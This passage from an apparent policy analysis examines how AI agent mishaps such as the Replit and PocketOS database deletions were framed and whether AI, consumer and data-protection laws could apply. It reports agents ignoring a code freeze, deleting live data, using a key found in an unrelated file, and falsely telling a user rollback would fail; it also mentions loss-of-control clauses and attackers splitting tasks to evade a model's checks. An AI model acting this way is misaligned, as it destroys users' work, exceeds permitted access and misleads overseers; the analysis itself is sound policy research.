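In *Crisis exploitation* (2009), Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe a "framing contest" in which officials and their critics compete to explain a major emergency, each trying to escape blame and to advance or defend policies. In their *Conclusions* (2008) to a book of case studies, they write that the sides dispute how severe the crisis is, what caused it, who is responsible and what should follow.

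Amazon disputed all four points. It called the interruption small, attributed it to access settings, blamed the user and announced a review process. Replit disputed very little. Lemkin had already published what happened, and Masad agreed with him about the severity and took responsibility.

The choice between denial and admission probably depends on how much the public already knows. *To blame or not to blame*, a Leiden Security and Global Affairs paper on Dutch mayors after local crises, notes that mayors could not credibly deny a crisis that was all over the news. The same seems true of companies. Masad was answering a customer's public posts, while Amazon was answering four anonymous sources two months after the event. How a mishap is described therefore depends partly on how it became public, so the description may not be an independent cause of what officials did next.

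Boin and colleagues describe opposition politicians, interest groups and public figures who gain from making a crisis look larger, but such opponents were weak in every case here. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that groups often mobilise after such events and try to widen the issue or contain it. The victims of agent mishaps had no organisation. Lemkin was a software investor who liked the product, and Crane reconciled with his host within three days. The lack of an organised opponent could explain the lack of regulation even without the fixable-bug frame, though a defender of the framing explanation could reply that the frame is one reason nobody organised.

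### Whether a mishap can be a focusing event

A focusing event draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term, and Thomas Birkland made it precise enough to measure in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By Birkland's definition, as quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal "the possibility of future harms", and the harm must be concentrated, or able to be concentrated, in one place or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time.

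The clause about future harms matters most here because it means an event that did little damage can still qualify. Three Mile Island is a precedent. Boin and colleagues call it a near-accident with a nuclear reactor, but say it opened American energy policy to change. A deleted database could also qualify if people accepted a causal story that made it a symptom of a larger problem.

Agent mishaps fit the other conditions less well. The deletions were sudden, but by 2026 they were not rare, and people did not all learn of them at once. Lemkin's followers learned of Replit's deletion from X, and the public learned of Amazon's interruption about two months after it happened.

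Birkland calls his events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw, and attention is often not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that opportunities for change tend to come from accumulated experience rather than single events. They also describe Kingdon's view that change requires a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood at the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 because it broke a long deadlock in Congress. American school shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups give incompatible accounts of the problem.

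A better description of the Replit deletion could have helped people recognize a problem, but it could not have supplied a bill or changed the mood of an administration that was trying to curb AI rules. Even crises with many victims often fail to produce reform. Boin and colleagues tabulate fourteen crises, including the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and the loss of two space shuttles. By their classification, seven led to policy reform and seven to fine-tuning or less. After a hall collapsed in Israel, an official commission urged a major restructuring, but no policy changed. Boin and colleagues did not choose these cases as a representative sample, so the proportion is only illustrative. Still, it suggests that a deleted customer list was unlikely to lead to a new statute, however it was described.

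### Testing the premises

The framing explanation works only if most of what people read described the mishap as a fixable bug, which was largely true only of the Replit case. Other mishaps were also described in other ways, and companies may more often blame user error. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 163 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses to incidents. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Companies more often answered a journalist's or regulator's question, and those answers often blamed a third party or the user. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its maker had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adjust it.

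Masad's prompt and full admission was therefore unusual. Although Xiao and colleagues found that the most common response to an AI incident was a statement from whoever caused the harm, they counted replies of every kind, including those that blamed the customer without promising a repair.

The explanation also requires that a policy reaction was forming for the description to stop. A forming reaction leaves traces, such as a complaint to an agency, a legislator's letter or a request for a hearing. In the coverage of the four main mishaps, the closest thing to such a trace is Crane's contact with lawyers. In Amazon's case, the public heard no description of the mishap between December and February, so secrecy, rather than framing, prevented a reaction during those weeks.

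Chinese authorities did restrict OpenClaw, although Yue had described her own loss as a rookie mistake, so mild descriptions did not prevent every reaction. The restriction also suggests that differences in governments' powers and their willingness to use them may matter more than the wording of any one post.

### The Replit deletion under four other descriptions

The hardest premise to test is that a different description would have given officials a reason to act, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Following Fearon's advice to change as little as possible, we can keep every fact of the Replit case, including the recovered data, the refund and Masad's new safeguards, and change only the description. We can then ask which official could have acted in July 2025, and whether that official would still have had a reason to act after the repair was announced.

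#### Loss of control

The most alarming description, and the one closest to the headlines, is that an agent ignored an order to stop and then misled its user about whether he could undo the damage. In the United States, a report in those terms would naturally have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. It could have examined the agent and published guidance, but it could not compel Replit to act. Britain's AI Security Institute was in a similar position. California legislators were then considering SB 53 and could have cited the deletion in debate, but the bill concerned developers of the most capable models, not firms that build products on them.

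There would still have been a reason to act after the repair, because the worry is about agents in general. But under this description, the issue would have gone to offices that could only advise, or to a legislature that would have needed many more such cases before it acted.

#### Deception of a customer

The agent generated a false statement that the rollback function would not work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, demand documents and seek binding orders. State attorneys general have similar powers. These regulators already existed, and a repair would not have ended their interest, because a company remains answerable for having misled people.

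Replit did not make the false statement in the ordinary sense, so investigators would have looked for a gap between what the company had promised about its product and what it knew the product did. One entrepreneur's experiment is weak evidence of that. Several similar complaints, or an advertisement promising that the agent obeys a code freeze, would have made an inquiry much more plausible, but either would have required different facts and not only a different description.

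#### Negligent product design

The evidence best fits the description that Replit let an agent work on live data without a barrier any experienced engineer would have installed, and Masad came close to conceding this. But that description mainly supports a lawsuit. Lemkin would have had to sue after his data was restored and his refund paid, and American courts generally limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical injury, not lost data. A legislator could have proposed a rule requiring a person to confirm destructive commands.

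A repair also weakens the negligence frame more than any other. If the fault was a missing barrier, building one resolves the complaint, at least for Replit. The negligence and fixable-bug frames attribute the incident to the same cause and differ only on whether the company should be punished.

#### Security breach

Software with excessive access destroyed records about business executives. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises American organisations on digital security, could have warned firms to give agents, like new employees, no more access than they need. The agency doesn't need proof of damage or a finding against Replit to issue an advisory.

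European data protection authorities have stronger powers, and EU law counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. It is doubtful that this law applied to Lemkin's database. If it did, the main duty to report would have fallen on Lemkin's organisation, because it decided how to use the data and Replit did not. Lemkin's organisation would then have been the first to answer questions, although it was the victim.

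The security frame makes an advisory quite plausible, and the deception frame makes an inquiry conceivable if other customers complained. None of the four frames makes a new binding rule likely. Loss of control is the most alarming description and attracts readers, but it is less useful to a regulator than the duller language of customer protection and data security, because it leads to offices without powers and they lead to offices that have them. So framing may have mattered, but only for small reactions, and more because the event wasn't connected to existing law than because people weren't frightened.

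### What studies of framing can add

An experiment with real readers would be better evidence than a thought experiment, which depends on the judgement of whoever conducts it. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same report of a deletion, with identical losses and an identical recovery, and vary only the passage on cause and responsibility. They would then ask which responses each group supports, from a public warning to a new law. With about 400 people reading each version, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%. One version should include the company announcing a repair, because the framing explanation is specifically about the effect of that announcement.

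Even a large effect on ordinary readers might not carry over to officials, who have budgets, legal limits and superiors, and who may read an incident report with more suspicion. Studies of officials in real contests are less controlled but closer to the question. Pille and Prins (2018) compared several Dutch mayors who had dealt with the aftermath of riots and, contrary to what theory had led them to expect, found no pattern linking framing strategy to success. The Leiden article, which may draw on the same research, reports that almost every successful outcome followed a strategy of acknowledging the crisis and blaming something external. Both findings can be true if unsuccessful mayors used that strategy too.

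The Leiden article attributes outcomes partly to media coverage and new facts from public inquiries, not to strategic communication alone. The result applies imperfectly to software companies, because a mayor is trying to survive a crisis everyone already recognises, while Masad was responding to an event most officials had probably never heard of. Framing could matter more at that earlier stage. A handful of cases is also too few to detect a moderate effect.

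### Who answers for an AI incident

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, before any of the four main mishaps. They found that responses were less common when the responsible company was known. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer were 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.

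In 2023, for example, students at a high school in New Jersey reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Although the police never recovered the images, they investigated, parents organised and demanded action, and the case added to calls for new legislation.

The framing explanation would predict this pattern. When nobody knows who built the system, there is no one to announce a repair, so people who want something done must turn to the authorities. But the cases also differ in other important ways. The victims in New Jersey were schoolgirls who had not chosen to use anything, and the harm was sexual abuse. A public that ignores a lost database may react to that even if a company promises a fix. Most of the "responses" in such cases also came from parents, police and politicians, whose reactions the editors had not originally meant to count. The editors began tagging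 only in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, which probably raised the deepfake share further.

Who is harmed also seems to matter. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post promising to improve. When another of its systems harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and two incidents can't establish a pattern. They also looked at seven incidents in which a company's system harmed its own users and someone responded. In three, legislators held the company to account, partly through existing trading and data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Lemkin and Yue were also users harmed by a company's own system, and nobody applied an existing law to their cases.

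### An event that nobody classes as an incident

A defender of the framing explanation can object that a thwarted reaction is the wrong thing to look for. If a description takes hold early enough, nobody comes to see the event as an incident. No official considers acting, so there is no letter or abandoned inquiry to find, and critics have nothing to contest. In that case, the framing would have succeeded so fully that it left no visible dispute.

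Shaffer Shane's work on the Twitter cropping algorithm supports this objection. He argues that people construct AI incidents rather than simply find them. Somebody has to point out behaviour that others had overlooked, gather people around it, and present it as a harm. On Twitter, much of this happened through a simple test that anyone could repeat. Each repetition produced a picture that kept its meaning when newspapers reprinted it. Without the test, a badly cropped photograph would have remained a minor annoyance.

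It is hard to build such a campaign around agent mishaps. Nobody would repeat Lemkin's experiment on a database they cared about. The nearest equivalent of the Twitter pictures is the agent's written confession, which spreads easily but puts the blame on the machine. Antigravity's failure was repeatable, but repeating it showed only a software defect, whereas the Twitter test showed an injustice that could offend people who had never used the cropping tool.

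Developers' safety reports may be a better example of early classification. Most of METR's public cases come from reports that Anthropic issued with its models, long technical documents that present the cases as research findings. Some of these cases might have become news if a victim had described them, but often there was no outside victim, so low harm could explain the lack of news coverage equally well.

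The objection is reasonable, but silence fits the low-harm explanation equally well. A defender of the framing explanation needs a case in which an official learned of the event, was inclined to act, and stopped on learning that the fault had been fixed. Such a decision would appear in an agency's files, perhaps as a complaint that staff closed because of the vendor's fix. Researchers could look for one through freedom of information requests to the FTC or state attorneys general. Several such cases would support the framing explanation more strongly than any number of reassuring company posts.

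## Whether the harms met any legal threshold

A legal threshold is the level or kind of harm at which a law requires a report or allows an authority to act. An agency can close a case because the vendor has fixed the fault only if some law let it open the case. If no agent mishap reached a threshold, few officials ever had to weigh a company's description of events, which would favour the low-harm explanation. Leaving aside bills introduced after July 2026, two groups of laws could have applied. The thresholds in laws written for AI are mostly numbers of deaths, injuries or dollars, while those in older laws on consumers, personal data and faulty products more often depend on the kind of event.

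### Laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 gives companies 15 days to report in most cases, ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Companies would have had to start reporting in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", postponed the high-risk rules. The reporting duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines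 for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a more precise definition of "serious". Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Whether the damage is permanent and how it affects livelihoods also matter. A disruption can be irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. The guidance excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors.

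Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, the code sets the same deadlines as Article 73 for the harms above and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The code therefore covers somewhat more than the definition in Article 3(49), which does not mention cybersecurity.

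The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm.
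3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

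New York's RAISE Act uses the same list but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, also counted events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm" as safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. The first example in that version was a frontier model acting on its own in a way its user had not requested, which comes close to describing most agent mishaps.

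### Laws that predate agents

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" to consumers, if they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The law sets no minimum dollar amount, and under FTC policy a small harm to many people can be substantial. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Deception does not require proof of loss.

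The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The organisation that decides how to use the data must notify the authorities within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A contractor that only handles the data must tell that organisation about any breach, whatever the risk.

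The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for professional purposes. Its preamble adds that people who can retrieve their data at no cost, for example from a backup, have not necessarily suffered a loss. Because the claim is private, no official needs to act on the case or even know about it.

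### The PocketOS deletion, test by test

PocketOS is the best of the four main mishaps to test because its effects reached outsiders and Crane described them in detail.

| Rule | In force in April 2026? | Does the deletion qualify? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | Coding is not a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Yes | Probably not | The data came back, and nobody broke in from outside |
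| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No injury, and a loss far below a billion dollars |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Same list as California's |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Yes | Possibly | What the vendors had promised, and how many firms lost how much |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes in kind, but probably outside its territory | PocketOS and its customers appear to be American |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No | No | Business data |

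The harms fell far short of California's threshold. SB 53 counts intangible property, so a deleted database could in principle be part of a catastrophe. But the only loss with a published figure, the $57,000 from an earlier deletion that Crane attributed to Cursor, would have to be about 17,500 times larger to reach the law's billion-dollar threshold. Crane could have called his own case a loss of control, but the law would still have required that someone was hurt.

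The code's category of cybersecurity breach fits better. The agent found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete data on another company's servers, and a person who did that to a stranger's account could face criminal charges. Anthropic could have answered that Crane's firm had set up the agent, left the key within its reach and owned the deleted data. That description seems more accurate, but a regulator who wanted to investigate could have started by treating the incident as a breach.

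The FTC is the only authority in the table that might plausibly have acted on the actual facts. It has long treated small businesses as consumers, and the rental firms could not have avoided the harm because they neither controlled the key nor knew it existed. Whether one bad weekend at a number of small firms counts as substantial injury is a matter of judgement. A deception case would not depend on that judgement, but the FTC would have had to find a safeguard that Cursor or Railway advertised and that did not work. Crane's claim that Cursor had admitted a critical bug four months earlier would have been a reasonable place to begin.

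#### If the agent had exposed personal data

The agent's deletion of the database created no legal duty to notify the people whose data it held, but copying the database to a public web address would have, even if nobody lost any money. Every American state requires firms to tell people when an outsider obtains certain personal data about them, typically including driving licence numbers, which car-rental firms tend to hold. In California, a firm that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send a copy of the notice to the attorney general. Repairing the fault would not remove the duty, because the people affected would still need to know.

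Under American law, a firm can delete every record it holds without having to notify anyone, while a firm that leaks a few hundred records must write to each person affected. Legislators designed these laws to prevent identity theft, so the duty to notify depends on who has seen the data, not on whether it still exists.

#### If the victims had been consumers

If Crane had run a photo-storage service for households and everything else had been the same, the outcome under the AI-specific laws would not have changed. The FTC would have had a stronger case, because the victims would indisputably have been consumers, and there might have been thousands of them. Families would still have had little to claim under the Product Liability Directive, even if it had already applied, because Railway recovered the data within three days.

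#### If a hospital had been the customer

If one of Crane's customers had been a large European hospital that kept its patient records on his software, the hospital would probably have had to notify the authorities, even though the records were recovered. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires essential services to report incidents that have caused, or are capable of causing, severe operational disruption.

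Loss of essential records counts under the AI Act only if it is irreversible, and on the Saturday nobody knew whether it was. The European Commission advises makers of high-risk systems who are unsure to submit an initial report within the two-day limit. If developers of general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, followed the same advice, a company that learned of the deletion from Crane's post on Saturday would have had to report by Monday 27 April, the day he announced the recovery.

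If one patient in California had been injured because doctors could not see a record, SB 53's third item would have applied, provided the deletion counted as a "loss of control" of a frontier model. The act does not define that phrase. Anthropic could say that the agent made a mistake during a routine task, while a critic could say that it searched for a key and took a destructive step nobody had asked for. That disagreement had no legal consequence in the actual PocketOS case, but after an injury the answer would have determined whether Anthropic had to tell California.

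#### If the loss had been permanent

If Railway had kept no off-site copies, Crane would have had a much better lawsuit and the FTC a larger injury to point to, but none of the AI-specific laws would have applied. Permanence is not a factor in SB 53, and it matters under the EU rules only for a system or victim that they already cover. Qu's wiped drive was a permanent loss, and it also falls short of every AI-specific threshold.

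Of the three properties that made the mishaps "low harm", the fact that the losses were private thus seems to matter most under existing law. Permanent losses would have changed little, and in California larger losses would have changed nothing unless they reached a billion dollars. An authority would have become involved at once if the agents had harmed a hospital instead of car-rental firms, or disclosed data instead of deleting it.

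#### How Replit differs

Lemkin's case was weaker on almost every test. It happened in July 2025, a few weeks before the EU's duty for general-purpose models began and two months before California enacted SB 53. Its only known victim recovered his data. But the case was easier for a regulator in two respects. Replit supplied the agent and hosted the database, so vendors could not have blamed each other as in the PocketOS case. The agent also generated a false statement about the rollback, although SB 53's deception clause would not have covered it because the clause concerns models that deceive their developers rather than customers.

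### Where a description can change the answer

Describing an incident differently cannot change whether it meets a numerical threshold, such as a billion dollars, 50 casualties or 500 residents. A company or journalist can dispute only the measurement. Other thresholds depend on how an event is categorized, such as whether a vendor deceived or neglected its customers, whether a deletion was a breach of security, or whether an agent had escaped control. In these cases, a lawyer can describe the same facts in two ways and get different legal results.

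The European Commission's draft excludes user error. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, and Yue called her lost emails a rookie mistake. Had their agents been high-risk systems, those descriptions could have taken the incidents outside Article 73. Masad's description would have done the opposite, because the draft treats as a malfunction anything an AI system does that its maker did not intend, and Masad had said that the deletion should never have been possible. If reporting duties reach ordinary agents, companies will have a reason to blame customers instead of admitting to bugs.

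The AI Act also makes the quick repair less useful as a defence. After a serious incident, a company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, and the draft counts software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations. Railway helped its customers by changing its deletion route within days, but if the incident had been reportable, an equally quick change to the AI system itself could have broken the law.

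A regulator can check the logs however a company described an event in its blog post. But under the AI-specific laws the developer first decides whether the event qualifies, and if it decides against, there may be no report to check. New York's legislators tried to limit this discretion. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) recounts that Hochul had proposed California's terms, which give companies 15 days to report and require a report only once an incident has definitely happened. The legislators got 72 hours, and under the final text that period also starts when a company learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that keeps calling an event a bug while its engineers suspect something worse would be in breach.

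### Who chose the thresholds

A defender of the framing explanation can argue that the harms from agent mishaps count as low only because of what legislators imagined when they set the threshold. Legislators chose the billion-dollar figure with a picture of AI failure in mind, and SB 53's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The numbers were also negotiable. A California Assembly analysis gives the threshold in an earlier draft as more than 100 deaths, compared with 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final act. The GDPR's drafters were thinking about records and the people in them, and they wrote a definition that a nine-second deletion meets without any dollar figure.

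This is partly right, but it does not show that the *fixable-bug* frame prevented regulation. The EU adopted its definition in June 2024, and California's focus on catastrophe goes back to a predecessor bill from the same year, when few people used agents. No company's reassuring post about a deleted database could have influenced either text. The thresholds were written with alarming scenarios in mind, which may have pushed them up, because people who worry about engineered pandemics have little reason to write rules about car-rental bookings. There is also a practical argument for a high threshold. The European Commission points out that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. The Loss of Control Observatory collected more than 1,600 posts in 2026, which suggests how many reports there could be.

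The reply is weaker for the period after July 2025, because lawmakers reopened all three texts after agent mishaps had been in the news. California passed SB 53 two months after the Replit deletion, with no provision for data losses below a billion dollars. By April 2026 New York had dropped the clause about evidence of increased risk, which a critic could have tried to apply to a mishap like Crane's. But as Route Fifty reported, the rewrite was meant largely to match California's language, so the change can be explained without supposing that a software company had reassured anyone.

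The EU is the most informative of the three. Its amending regulation of July 2026 postponed incident reporting, but it also banned AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent, and its preamble cites developments since the original Act. Legislators could therefore add a rule about a new harm even while deregulating. They also knew that agents existed, because "Agentic AI" appears in an annex as an example in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. They probably considered sexual abuse urgent but not lost databases, though the regulation's text cannot show what they would have done if someone had campaigned as hard about agents.

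### What the definitions miss

These rules have gaps even for serious agent failures. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without the sellers agreeing to do so. No single algorithm malfunctioned, so it is unclear who would have to report the incident. They also mention a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless to the AI model performing them.

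A related problem, and the one most relevant to ordinary mishaps, is that small harms can add up. If 20,000 firms each lost $57,000 to coding agents in a year, the total would be $1.14 billion, but it would not meet SB 53's $1 billion threshold, which counts only losses from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the losses were one incident because one faulty model update caused them all. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved question whether the same failure, repeated across many deployments, counts once or many times.

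Outsiders also have few ways to report incidents. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no structured route in the EU draft for users, researchers or whistleblowers, so Crane could not have used Article 73 even if his case had qualified. California does let members of the public report, but they must explain why the incident meets the definition. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This matters because outsiders notice things that companies miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

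California exempts developers' reports from its public records law, and the section as Counsel Stack reproduces it requires only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. Researchers therefore cannot use these reports to find out whether officials ever dropped a case because the vendor had fixed the fault.

Britain has no comparable threshold. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, warned that the UK had no effective system for reporting AI incidents and that its sector regulators were unlikely to pick up new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. He wanted the government to stop learning about such harms from the news. Public databases are only a partial substitute. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of them and found that reporting was voluntary and unrewarded, and that four named people had submitted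 about half of the AI Incident Database's entries.

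## Small and reversible harms that regulators did act on

Officials in Italy, the United States and China have reacted to other events that injured nobody and cost little, or whose costs people mostly recovered. If those harms were as small as the ones from agent mishaps, the low-harm explanation goes too far in ruling out a reaction no matter how the mishaps were described, at least where an authority already had the power to act.

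### ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. OpenAI found that the fault could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and billing details, including the last four digits of their payment cards. It counted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected.

OpenAI described this as a fixable bug, and nobody has shown that the description was wrong. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the fault to open-source software, apologised and assured users that their data faced no continuing risk. The company fixed the fault the day it appeared. ChatGPT was not an agent, and the fault lay in ordinary code rather than the AI model, so "software bug" fitted this event better than it fits most agent mishaps.

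Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president issued the order alone, under an urgent procedure that requires the full board to ratify it within 30 days. The board ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. The order relied on the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

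It is not obvious how much the leak had to do with this. The English text of the order, Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), does not mention the leak. It gives four other grounds:

- OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false.
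- The service did not check users' ages.

But the news agency AGI mentioned the leak when it reported the order in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). According to Garante Privacy's later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the whole case began with an inquiry that officials opened after reading press reports of the bug.

The leak probably drew the officials' attention to OpenAI, and they then found problems that fixing the bug had not solved. Even a fully accurate account of the bug would not have answered a question about training data. A regulator can therefore accept a company's explanation of an incident and still act, because the incident can give it a reason to examine the rest of the business.

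In April the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI took a list of measures, most of them due by the end of the month. They included a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had carried out these measures, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The company had repaired the bug within a day, but it still led to binding demands on ChatGPT in under six weeks.

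In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not notified it of the leak, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and after a hearing on 18 March 2026 Rome's ordinary court annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company that handles data across several EU countries answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over.

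The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings but never examined whether OpenAI had broken data protection law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) pointed out. The judgment therefore does not support the claim that 440 exposed users were too few to matter, nor does it vindicate the Garante. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", but the urgent order had its effect years before any court ruled.

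### Recalls of driving software

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose driver-assistance software could take them through some all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. The company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the behaviour. Tesla had offered the feature since October 2020. NHTSA officials met the company on 10 and 19 January, and on 20 January Tesla decided to disable the feature.

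Tesla had deliberately designed the cars to roll through stop signs when they detected no moving traffic or pedestrians nearby. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted afterwards that there had been no safety issue. NHTSA did not need to point to an accident, because American law defines a safety defect by unreasonable risk, and every state requires drivers to stop at a stop sign.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a better test of the fixable-bug frame. In September 2025 a video showed one of its cars in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, less than a month later. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty similar incidents there that autumn, some after Waymo had told the district about software updates. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said it had identified and corrected a software problem, and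 in December it filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles.

#### How a recall treats a bug

A software recall is consistent with most of what a company means by "fixable bug". The carmaker identifies the fault and writes the fix, and in both of these cases it sent the fix to the cars over the internet, so no owner had to visit a garage. Musk has complained that "recall" is the wrong word for such an update, and to the owner it looks like any other update.

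A manufacturer that decides a safety defect exists must report it to NHTSA within five working days. The report must identify the affected vehicles, describe the defect and the remedy, and set out the events that led to the decision. The manufacturer must also notify owners and tell NHTSA how many vehicles have been repaired. NHTSA can reopen the matter if the remedy does not work, and it can seek penalties for late or false reports.

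A company that describes a mishap as a fixable bug in a blog post gives officials reasons not to step in, but when it makes the same claims in a recall, the regulator can check them and punish the company if they are false. This matters because, according to the Austin reports, Waymo had already offered the school district repairs that did not fully work. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, opened a separate inquiry into the school bus incidents.

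Nothing like this existed for Replit. Masad published his safeguards voluntarily, and nobody outside the company had to check that they worked or that every customer had them. Under a recall system for coding agents, he could have described the deletion exactly as he did, but he would have had to file that description with an authority and report on the repair.

Each recall covers one maker's product, so it does not correct a fault shared by the whole industry unless the agency goes on to question the other makers. The same limit would have applied in Lemkin's case.

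### The flash crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. Automated trading made the fall faster and deeper. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level shortly before the collapse, so someone who had sold at half the normal price got nothing back. The losses were mostly reversible, but they were also public and costly, so the case only helps answer whether reversibility keeps regulators away.

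After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American stock exchanges proposed on 18 May to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% within five minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, approved the rule on 10 June. Congress did not need to act, because American exchanges write their own binding rules and the SEC approves them.

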